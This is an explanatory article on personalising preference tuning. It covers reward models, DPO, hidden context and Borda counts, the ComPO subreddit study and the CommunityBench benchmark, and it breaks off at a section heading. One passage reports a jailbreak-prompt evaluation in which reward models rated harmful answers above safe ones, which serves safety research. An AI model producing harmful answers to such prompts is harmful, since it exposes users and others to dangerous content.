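# Conditioning language models and reward models on community or user context

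## Why a single reward averages over groups, and what context adds

Conditioning on context fits one language model to the different people who use it. Developers usually tune a chat model on judgments pooled from many raters, so the model suits an average rater who may not match any actual group of users. A conditioned model receives extra input with the user's question, such as the name of a community or a few of the user's past choices. It can then answer the same question tersely for one person and at length, with sources, for another. The approach borrows from recommender systems, which match products and content to people with similar tastes, and some of the theory behind it comes from the study of voting.

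### How preference tuning works

A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible response y given a prompt x, computing it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call a model that answers people the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. This distinguishes it from the reward model, a second network that only scores the policy's responses.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a courteous apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. Hardly anyone would prefer the rude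 response, so pooling the raters' preferences does no harm on pairs like this.

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r(x, y). To train it, developers need a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Under that rule, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

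Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a score gap of 0 into a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73%, and a gap of 2.2 into 90%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The usual test is reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (those not used in training) in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

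Next, developers train the policy to write responses that score well. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, p_ref, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it trained on. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this trade-off has a known form:

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The smaller β is, the more a small difference in reward matters.

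Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round. If the reward fixes the best policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely β log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps, so the shared term cancels. Their method, DPO, therefore trains the policy on preference pairs directly, by minimising

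−log σ(β log[p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)])

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that one reward describes everyone's preferences. Evaluators mostly compare trained policies by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or another language model) picks one policy's response over the other's.

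### A 60/40 split

In a simple example, two groups of raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt. Each rater in the larger group, which makes up 60% of raters, prefers A with probability 0.9, while each rater in the smaller group prefers A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability that a rater prefers A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A reward model given only the prompt and the response can at best match this probability, so it learns a reward gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), about 0.32. It therefore always ranks A above B, which matches 58% of choices overall, but 90% in the larger group and only 10% in the smaller.

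If the reward model also receives the group as an input, it learns a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), about +2.2, for the larger group and −2.2 for the smaller, and it is right 90% of the time in both. The other 10% comes from disagreement or inconsistency within each group, which information about the group cannot remove.

Even a reward gap as small as 0.32 can make the policy strongly favor A. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the odds of A by e^3.2, about 25, so the tuned policy writes A 96% of the time. (With β at 1, it would write A 58% of the time.) Tuning can therefore turn a 58–42 split among raters into a 96–4 split in the output. Some pipelines remove the minority preference before training. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the common practice of merging several raters' labels by majority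 vote or rank aggregation. With a large panel, the vote here goes to A, and the merged dataset doesn't show that any raters preferred B.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this arithmetic. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers A, and E the average over users. A system that must choose before it knows the user can give the preferred answer at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of the time. A system that knows the user first can reach E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. In the 60/40 example, the two numbers are 0.58 and 0.90. The paper's own example is a 51–49 split on a subjective question, where always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of people every time, and drawing answers in proportion to their popularity fails everyone about half the time.

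### What a reward model learns when the difference is hidden

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model, such as a rater's identity, instructions or inconsistency. They prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

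The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, then B, then C, while 40% rank B first, then C, then A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C, for an average of 0.6. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 0.7. The single reward therefore ranks B above A, even though most raters prefer A to B, because C was in the comparison set. So "the average rater's taste" only loosely describes what a pooled reward captures.

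Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. The mention is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units to the average user, yet it loses 80% of its comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it lower, because comparisons record which response a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no deterministic procedure can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

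The learned ranking still agrees with the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response. A split like the one between the 60% and the 40% is not noise of that kind, because whatever raises A's benefit for a rater lowers B's. Average benefit is also not obviously the right target, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues concede, catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

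Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution is either a mean and a variance or a set of probabilities over fixed values, and it is wider for responses that raters disagree about. From these distributions they compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses accounts for. The rest is the effect of hidden context.

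In one test, half the comparisons in the dataset recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was more harmless, with no labels showing which standard applied to each pair. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 on the two together, so the method detected the unlabeled mixture. A second test used jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its spread cut this to 13.4% with the ladder version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The mean-and-variance version reduced the rate only to 20.3%.

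That does improve safety, but it does little for the smaller group in the 60/40 example. The spread can show that raters disagree about A, but not which users want it, a limit that *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also points out. A system that is cautious when the spread is wide would tend to avoid both A and B in favour of something blander.

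### Steerable pluralism

Once developers know that raters split, they still have to decide how the model should respond. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three options. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so in the 60/40 example its reply contains both A and B. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population's frequencies, giving A 58% of the time and B 42%. A steerably pluralistic model gives A when steered towards the larger group and B when steered towards the smaller.

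Sorensen and colleagues define steerability with respect to a set of attributes, which may be cultures, schools of thought or particular values. A model is steerable if, given a prompt x and an attribute a from the set, its response faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Conditioning on context is an attempt to build such models. A later survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), also classifies personalisation for a single user as steerable pluralism.

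Faithfulness is easier to check for a doctrine than for a population, because a given ethical theory may allow only one answer to a dilemma, but a community has dissenters, like the 10% in each group above. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes invite stereotyping, because they hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent, and that somebody has to decide which attributes a model may take on. The definition requires only that the response fit the attribute, so a response can meet it even when the attribute describes the person asking poorly.

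### From r(x, y) to r(x, y, c)

On paper the change is small. The reward r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, c), where c is the context, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B, given c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))

The policy p(y | x) becomes p(y | x, c), and the DPO loss is unchanged except that c is added wherever x appears. The training data need one more column, which records who made each choice or which group that person belongs to. Barreto and colleagues consider this a light requirement, since an anonymous rater number is enough for their method. The context has to change how the model scores one response relative to another, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If the model only adds a bonus that depends on c, so that r(x, y, c) = r(x, y) + b(c), the bonus cancels and the predictions stay the same.

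Several quite different things can serve as c:

- A community's name, or a description of its norms in ordinary words.
- A group's answers to survey questions, from which the model has to extrapolate to new ones.
- A user history, meaning a record of a person's earlier conversations, choices or writing. The model can read it as text, or a smaller network can compress the choices into a user vector, a short list of numbers that stands for that user.
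- A persona, which is a description in words of a user or a type of user.
- A demographic prompt, which states attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity or nationality.

A person's own choices are direct evidence of their taste, which makes them better evidence than a demographic label. The label applies to everyone who shares it, so the model has to infer the rest from what it learned about such people in training.

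Developers can use a conditioned reward in several ways. They can train the policy against r(x, y, c) while varying the context, or run DPO with c in the prompt. They can also leave the policy unchanged, sample several drafts from it and keep the one with the highest conditioned reward, which is called best-of-n. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists an intermediate option, in which the reward guides a shared policy during generation.

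Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 40 drafts per prompt, using a reward model fitted to each user from 30 choices. Its picks did better than those of a reward model that ignored the user, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. The users were simulated, each liking or disliking 13 measurable features of text such as length, so the result is stronger evidence about the mechanism than about people.

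However, best-of-n can only choose among the drafts it gets. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, the pooled policy writes B about 4% of the time, so ten drafts include at least one B only about a third of the time, and forty drafts about four-fifths of the time. Even a reward model that predicts the smaller group's preferences exactly will often have no suitable draft to choose, because the earlier tuning has made that group's preferred answer rare.

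Another option is to train a separate model for each group. This would work with two large groups, where one model would learn a gap of +2.2 and the other a gap of −2.2, but it splits the data. People who disagree about A and B still agree about many things, such as that an answer should address the question, and each model has to learn these again from its own share of the pairs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares one pooled reward model, one model per user, and a shared model with a small user-specific part. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the shared model beat the pooled one by 10–15% on AUC-ROC, a measure of how well the scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. The per-user models did poorly.

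The number of groups also grows fast. Thirteen features that a person may like or dislike define 8,192 types of user. Separate models also can't serve an unseen user, someone with no data in the training set, unless that person belongs to a group that already has a model. A conditioned model can accept a new c for that user, but whether it uses it sensibly has to be tested.

### When context can help

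Context can improve the choice of response only if the groups disagree and the prompt does not already reveal the group.

Groups disagree, in the sense used here, when they prefer different responses, not just when one prefers the same response more strongly. If the larger group prefers A with probability 0.9 and the smaller with probability 0.6, the pooled probability is 0.78 and the single reward picks A. A conditioned reward also picks A for both groups, so both rewards are right 78% of the time. Context would make the estimated reward gaps more accurate for each group but would not change any ranking.

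Context can do harm when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes users generally needs more training data to reach the same error, so a model that ignores who the user is often works better for a like-minded population. Their error bound also depends on how many people supplied the data. Adding raters drives part of the error towards zero, but collecting more comparisons from the same few raters does not remove it. Kang (2026) gives a related condition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. When a model combines shared features with a vector per user, the users in the data must differ along every dimension of taste that could change which response is best. Kang also calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, since some studies report gains and others find that pooled baselines match or beat them.

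Differences in which pairs each test contains may explain part of that conflict. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used other reward models in place of raters and kept only the examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. That is a fair way to study disagreement, but a gain on such a set will overstate the gain on everyday prompts, where most people want similar things.

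If everyone who asks and rates a given question belongs to one group, then r(x, y) is already that group's reward, and adding c changes nothing. A prompt that only partly reveals the group reduces the benefit of c without eliminating it. Suppose the wording of a prompt implies that 95% of the people behind it come from the larger group in the 60/40 example. The single reward is then right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, and naming the group raises that to 90%, a gain of 4 points instead of 32. Real communities' questions contain such clues, and *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that a community's name helped less when a classifier could guess the community from the post.

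## ComPO: putting the community's name in the prompt

Kumar and colleagues tested one of the simplest kinds of context, the name of an online community. Their method, ComPO (community preference optimization), puts that name before the user's question and otherwise leaves preference tuning unchanged. The communities are subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit. Members vote comments up or down, which creates a public record of the answers each subreddit liked.

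The paper dates from 2024, and Kumar and colleagues published the final version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. All their experiments use Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The results are the starting point of work on community context, but they are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same information.

### From votes to preference pairs

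Kumar and colleagues had to construct pairs of answers because Reddit users don't compare answers two at a time. They took posts that ask a question and paired two direct replies to the same post when the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one. Earlier comments have longer to collect votes, so extra exposure probably doesn't explain the later comment's lead.

Suppose one comment appears at 9:00 and ends with 40 votes, and another appears at noon and ends with 90. The noon comment becomes the preferred response. If the totals were reversed, the rule would discard the pair, because the 9:00 comment might have more votes only because it was up three hours longer.

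The timing rule comes from Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a 2023 collection of 385,000 Reddit pairs. Its documentation also gives some support for the two-to-one threshold. The Stanford researchers trained a model on pairs from a cooking forum, using only those at or above that ratio and no more than five from any post. It predicted preferences between responses with closer scores better than a model trained on more data.

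Kumar and colleagues also kept at most five pairs per thread. They dropped comments that contained links or images, comments by the person who asked, and pairs in which one comment had over five times as many sentences as the other. The dataset, ComPRed, has 1.37 million training pairs from 184 subreddits: 71 on science, 63 on politics, 37 on gender and sexuality, 11 on finance and 5 on history. These counts add up to 187 because three subreddits appear in two domains. The data is public in the *compred* repository of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where two of the paper's authors work.

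Within a domain, the subreddits discuss similar subjects but differ in their norms or values. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/history take similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed answers with sources. The domains are very uneven in size. The gender and sexuality domain supplies just over half the training pairs, and one of its subreddits, r/childfree, has about four times as many pairs as the whole history domain.

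### What an upvote records

Voters on Reddit can see how others have voted, so their votes are not independent judgments. Glenski and Weninger (2016) measured the effect by experiment in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. For several months, their program cast one random upvote or downvote on new Reddit comments, or left them alone, and recorded the scores four days later. Across 96,486 comments, one downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average. One upvote had no clear effect on the average comment, though it raised the scores of posts by 11%.

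An earlier experiment, *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013), found the opposite asymmetry. Artificial upvotes raised final ratings by 25%, while other users corrected artificial downvotes. The 101,281 comments came from an unnamed news site that, according to MIT News, worked much like Reddit. Ranking may explain the difference. Reddit orders comments by score, so a comment with an early downvote sinks, and fewer people see it and correct its score.

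The two-to-one threshold gives some protection against this. If two comments are equally good and one takes a stray downvote, the downvoted comment ends on average with about 63% of the other's score, a ratio of 1.6, which is too small for the pair to enter the dataset. But the rule depends only on the ratio, so it treats four votes against two the same as 4,000 against 2,000, even though a couple of voters decide the label in the smaller case.

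Those voters are also a minority of the people who read a subreddit. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged everything that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their activity. The users had not opened 73% of the posts they voted on. The 73% figure probably overstates how carelessly people vote on comments, since a comment's text is already on the screen when someone votes on it.

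The preferred comment is also not necessarily the more factual one, as Stanford's documentation warns, and a recent experiment suggests that training models on popularity makes them less factual. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict Reddit scores and used it to tune several small language models. Factuality fell in every condition, even when the language model was tuned only on ordinary chat prompts and never saw a Reddit thread, so the reward alone was enough to cause the drop.

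Votes do still carry information about how communities differ. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicts votes in 45 subreddits with a model that weighs 19 attributes of a comment, including formality, humour, and values such as tradition or achievement. The weights it learned are mostly what a Reddit user would expect. Length matters in r/AskHistorians, sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance, and empathy in support groups. Much of what a conditioned model can learn from votes is therefore style and tone.

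### Training with the name

ComPO first uses supervised finetuning to train a model to reproduce the preferred comment, then trains it on the preference pairs with DPO. In both stages, the input is the subreddit's name followed by the question, so the input for a political question might begin with "r/conservative". Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the five domains.

ComPO writes the community's name in ordinary text instead of adding a new token for each community. Earlier work on personalisation had found that existing words do just as well, and they don't enlarge the vocabulary as communities are added. Ordinary text may also help because Llama 2 could already have learned something about people on r/conservative from its original training.

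DPO starts from the finetuned model, which also has the community's name in its prompt, and uses β = 0.1. The implied reward depends only on how the trained model's probabilities differ from the finetuned model's, so a tendency already learned in finetuning, such as writing long comments for r/AskHistorians, adds nothing to the reward. DPO then has to learn which comments the community prefers among the kinds that community usually gets.

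For comparison, Kumar and colleagues finetuned one model without names and one with names, and trained a plain DPO model with no names at either stage. They did not give plain DPO the name at test time because, in early trials, adding it to models trained without names had brought no improvement and had garbled some outputs. *Handle with CARE* (2026) and *CommunityBench* (2026) later examined whether a stronger general model can use a name without special training on it.

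The table gives the main results in percent. GPT-4 judged the win rates in the last two columns.

| Domain | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | ComPO's win rate over plain DPO | Win rate of ComPO with a random name over ComPO with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
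| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

### The name barely improves predictions of votes

The reward accuracies come from a preliminary experiment in which Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with and without the community's name, then tested them on held-out pairs. Including the name raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The 1.1-point gain on history amounts to about eight of 714 test pairs, which could easily be luck. The gain on gender and sexuality is less likely to be luck, since it amounts to about 220 of 18,412 pairs.

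These gains are much smaller than the jump from 58% to 90% in the 60/40 example, where both groups judged the same two responses. In ComPRed, each pair comes from one thread in one subreddit, so the data rarely if ever shows two communities disagreeing about the same comments. Most communities would presumably also agree about many of the pairs. Votes are noisy too. Stanford's own models reached only about 73% on SHP, a different set of Reddit pairs, so accuracies in the mid-sixties may not leave much room for improvement.

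Kumar and colleagues present this experiment as motivation and don't use the reward models to train ComPO. That caution seems right, because a reward model that predicts better need not produce a better language model. When Scott and Roberts gave their reward model Reddit metadata such as the subreddit's name, it predicted scores better, but the language model tuned with it did worse. Their tests covered general skills such as recognising jokes and sentiment, so the result isn't evidence against using names to suit a model to a particular community.

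### Win rates over plain DPO

The main experiment tests whether ComPO writes better responses. GPT-4 received the subreddit's name, a question and two responses in random order, and picked the response it judged would get more upvotes there. It preferred ComPO to plain DPO 55% to 62% of the time. Each domain had hundreds or thousands of questions, so the preference can't be explained by which questions happened to be chosen.

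The result is harder to interpret because, without preference tuning, finetuning with the community's name brought no clear gain over finetuning without it. The model finetuned with names won 49.6% to 52.2% of comparisons with the model finetuned without them in four domains, and 55.2% in history, the smallest domain. Kumar and colleagues conclude that finetuning alone does not personalise a model and that preference tuning is needed.

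If preference tuning is what makes the name useful, ComPO should beat the name-conditioned finetuned model by more than plain DPO does. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough idea of how much more, because under it the log-odds of winning add up. In finance, plain DPO beat the finetuned model 58.2% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.33. ComPO beat plain DPO 56.7% of the time, which is 0.27. The sum is 0.60, so ComPO should win about 64.5% of its comparisons with the finetuned model. It won 58.4%, almost exactly what plain DPO managed without any name. The other domains show the same pattern:

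| Domain | Plain DPO's win rate over finetuning with the name | ComPO's expected win rate over the same model | ComPO's actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 58.2 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Science | 57.4 | 62.8 | 57.4 |
| History | 65.4 | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| Politics | 61.4 | 70.2 | 62.0 |
| Gender and sexuality | 56.2 | 61.0 | 56.2 |

ComPO beats plain DPO head to head, yet the two do equally well against a common opponent. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 mostly judged general quality when one response was clearly weaker, and considered fit with the subreddit only when two preference-tuned responses were about equally good. The name would then affect the verdict only in close comparisons. Against the finetuned model without names, ComPO did better than plain DPO in every domain, though only by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

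### Swapping in a random subreddit

A community's name can change a model's responses even if the model hasn't learned what the name means. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues ran, in effect, a wrong-user test for communities. They regenerated ComPO's responses with the subreddit's name replaced by a random one from the same domain. In every domain, GPT-4 preferred the responses with the right name more often, choosing those with the random name only 41% to 48% of the time. The effect was largest in politics and smallest in finance.

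The random draw came from the full list of subreddits. If that list included the correct subreddit, about a fifth of the history questions kept their own subreddit's name, so the true effect for history questions is slightly larger than the figure given.

A larger problem is that a random subreddit changes the topic as well as the audience. The science domain includes r/dentistry and r/tarantulas, and the politics domain includes r/ukpolitics and r/syriancivilwar. If the prompt for a question about a cracked tooth names r/tarantulas, the answer may be worse only because the model has drifted off topic, so a worse answer doesn't show that the model has learned what dentists prefer. Swapping r/history with r/AskHistorians, or r/askmen with r/askwomen, would better test whether the model has learned a community's preferences. Later swap tests on individual users control for topic in a similar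 way.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. In every domain except science, ComPO with the right name beat plain DPO, which had no name, by more than it beat itself with the wrong name, although a misleading name ought to hurt more than no name. In finance, it beat plain DPO 56.7% of the time and its own wrong-name responses only 52.2%. Part of ComPO's advantage may therefore come from training with names rather than from seeing the right name at test time. In the human evaluation, 18.8% of plain DPO's responses were marked as gibberish by at least one annotator, against 14.2% of ComPO's, which suggests some difference in general quality. This explanation is tentative because nobody compared wrong-name responses with plain DPO directly, and the previous table shows that the result can't be reliably inferred from the other win rates.

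### GPT-4 and the human annotators

The prompts for ComPO and for GPT-4, the judge, named the subreddit each question came from, but the prompts for plain DPO did not. A response could therefore win by matching what GPT-4 associates with a subreddit, even if the members would not have liked it. The judging instructions also mixed two standards: which response would get more upvotes in the subreddit and, at the end, which was best in quality and relevance.

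Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such a judge predicts real votes. They had GPT-4o, a later model than the one Kumar and colleagues used, choose between human-written comments, and their trained system's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GPT-4o was right at most 68% of the time, and probably much less.

Kumar and colleagues also collected human judgments. They could not recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for active Reddit users who resembled those members, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these annotators, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the newcomers spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. The study collected three judgments on each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. It left out science because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

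The annotators favoured ComPO in 46.5% of judgments and plain DPO in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. Without the ties, ComPO's share is 55.6%, near the bottom of the range that GPT-4 gave. People judging the same question tend to agree, so the 717 judgments carry less information than 717 independent ones would. Allowing roughly for this, the margin of error is about 9 points, only slightly smaller than the 9.4-point gap between the two methods.

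Agreement between annotators was modest. Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.36, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This average is somewhat inflated because, when a batch had more than three annotators, Kumar and colleagues kept the three who agreed best. The human majority matched GPT-4's choice 69.8% of the time.

Results varied a lot between subreddits. ComPO had its largest lead on r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%) and also led on r/AskWomen (51.1% to 36.7%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that naming the community helps most when its voice is furthest from a language model's default, which earlier studies had found to lean liberal and male.

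The history subreddits gave mixed results, even though ComPO had its highest GPT-4-judged win rate there, at 62%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the small amount of history data or the small model, but either problem should have lowered the GPT-4 win rate too. This conflict is a reason to trust the 62% less than the other win rates.

Under their guidelines, annotators were to treat wrong facts and numbers as minor errors. When a choice was hard, they were to picture the community's most typical member and ask which response that person would upvote. So the human evaluation, like GPT-4's, measures how well a response fits an outsider's picture of the typical member.

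### When the question already names the community

ComPO's win rates over plain DPO are well short of 100%, and Kumar and colleagues suspected that the name is often redundant because the question already reveals the subreddit. To test this, they trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of ComPO beating the baseline on a question changed with the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right subreddit.

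The coefficient was −0.0234, with a p-value of 0.004. As expected, ComPO wins less often when the subreddit is easier to guess, but the effect is small. Suppose ComPO wins 57% of the time on questions whose subreddit the classifier is certain of. If the classifier instead gave the right subreddit a probability of only 1%, the log probability would fall by 4.6 and the odds of a win would rise by about 11%, bringing the win rate to just under 60%. Redundancy therefore explains only a little of the gap between ComPO's win rates and 100%.

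The classifier's scores for single subreddits partly support this explanation. It was perfect on r/dentistry and r/robotics and did well on much of science, where the name improved reward accuracy by only 0.1 points. It was poor at recognising r/Conservative, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 31 out of 100, and human annotators liked ComPO most on that subreddit. A question about taxes or news sources could come from almost any political forum, so the name adds information the question lacks.

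Based on this, Kumar and colleagues suggest that a service could use a large general model for questions that reveal their community and smaller, conditioned models for questions that don't.

### Disagreement inside a community

Reddit publishes vote totals, not individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to assume that each community has one set of preferences. They acknowledge that this assumption may hide differences between members. Pooling raters is still a problem within each community, because a model that sees only the subreddit's name cannot tell which kind of member is asking.

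The ComPO paper also warns that optimising for a community's approval may create echo chambers, because the model may learn the community's stereotypes, narrow the views its members come across, and alienate those who disagree with the majority. One of its examples shows how this could happen. A user of r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. Plain DPO recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the BBC and several similar outlets. ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three annotators preferred its answer. Neither response offered any evidence of accuracy, which is what the user had asked about, and ComPO's list fits what people expect a conservative forum to upvote.

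Kumar and colleagues recommend that systems with real users combine community context with responses that present several viewpoints, controls that people can inspect and change, and information about the individual user. ComPO, which they call a prototype, uses only the community's name.

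## CommunityBench and CARE: describing a community in words

ComPO gave a small model only a subreddit's name and trained the model to use it. A developer could instead give a large general model a few sentences describing the community, with no further training. This costs less and could work for communities that no training set covers. Jiayu Lin and Zhongyu Wei of Fudan University tested the idea on 6,919 subreddits in *CommunityBench*, released in January 2026. Later that year, Nuan Wen, Chanbin Lim and Xuezhe Ma of the University of Southern California tested a version of it on reactions to the news, in *Handle with CARE*.

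### How CommunityBench describes a subreddit

Lin and Wei had GPT-4o write each profile in two parts. For one part, GPT-4o read the subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and summarised the members' shared values and outlook. For the other, it read the top 20 comments in a thread and described how people there write, how they respond to one another, and how their opinions divide. In the shortest version, each part has three bullet points of at most 15 words, so the whole profile is at most 90 words long.

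Each test question is a Reddit post, and the answer options are real comments on that post, with an average of four per question. Lin and Wei picked comments that differ in wording, sentiment and popularity so that the options aren't near-copies.

Lin and Wei also needed to know how the community's votes divided among the options. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score (upvotes minus downvotes), and a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. It does publish the share of a post's votes that are upvotes, so they used that ratio, r, to estimate the missing counts. The simplest way is to assume that the comments have the same ratio as the post, in which case a comment with net score s has s / (2r − 1) votes in total. They also added a fixed number of imaginary votes, split in the ratio r, to steady the estimates for comments with few votes.

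Suppose 90% of the votes on a post are upvotes. A comment with a net score of 40 then has 50 votes, 45 of them up, and a comment with a net score of 8 has 10 votes, 9 of them up. Adding ten imaginary votes to each comment, 9 of them up, gives 54 and 18 upvotes, so the estimated shares are 75% and 25%.

These are shares of upvotes, not of members, since a member can upvote several comments or none. CommunityBench also doesn't require the preferred comment to be the later one, as ComPO does, so some of its preferred comments may have won because they were posted earlier.

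### Picking the community's favourite

In the first task, the model receives the profile, the post and the options, and picks the option with the most support. In the second, it predicts each option's share of the votes. In the third, it receives the options with their vote shares and identifies which of several communities produced them. In the fourth, it writes its own reply in the community's style, and three other language models judge the replies in pairs.

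The table shows results for five of the 17 models. Percentages are accuracies.

| Model | Picks the favourite | Gives the favourite the largest share | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) | Divergence from the true shares | Identifies the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 0.15 | 0.136 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 32.3% | 0.14 | 0.131 | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 34.5% | 0.17 | 0.114 | 82.2% |
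| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.8% | 33.4% | 0.14 | 0.136 | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 9.6% | 0.01 | 0.113 | 29.2% |

The best model picked the community's favourite 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the 7B version scored 35.3% and a model ten times larger scored 36.8%. All 17 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Lin and Wei report no human score, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do. Votes depend partly on a comment's timing, which even a long-standing member couldn't judge from the text.

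Predicting the spread of opinion was harder. When the models assigned a share to every option, their top-ranked option was the true favourite at most 34.5% of the time. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, never exceeded 0.17.

A low value in the divergence column does not necessarily mean that a model predicted a community's preferences well. The column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest value, but its rankings were almost unrelated to the real ones. It may often have given several options equal shares. If votes split 60, 20, 13 and 7%, which is about as spread out as the benchmark's average question, a guess of 25% for every option has a divergence of 0.11, the same as R1's score, without using any knowledge of the community.

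Identifying the community looks much easier, with GPT-4o right 84.3% of the time. However, when Lin and Wei hid the vote shares, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. Both models could mostly match the text's subject and vocabulary to a profile without knowing what the members preferred. Topic caused a similar problem in ComPO's random-name test.

R1 came first by a wide margin in the writing task, despite its poor results elsewhere. The judges assessed how well each reply matched the profile's tone and style. Their majority verdict agreed with human annotators on 97% of wins, but the annotators used the same profile. So the task measures how well replies fit GPT-4o's description of a subreddit, which its members might not find accurate.

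### More detail helps, and small communities do worse

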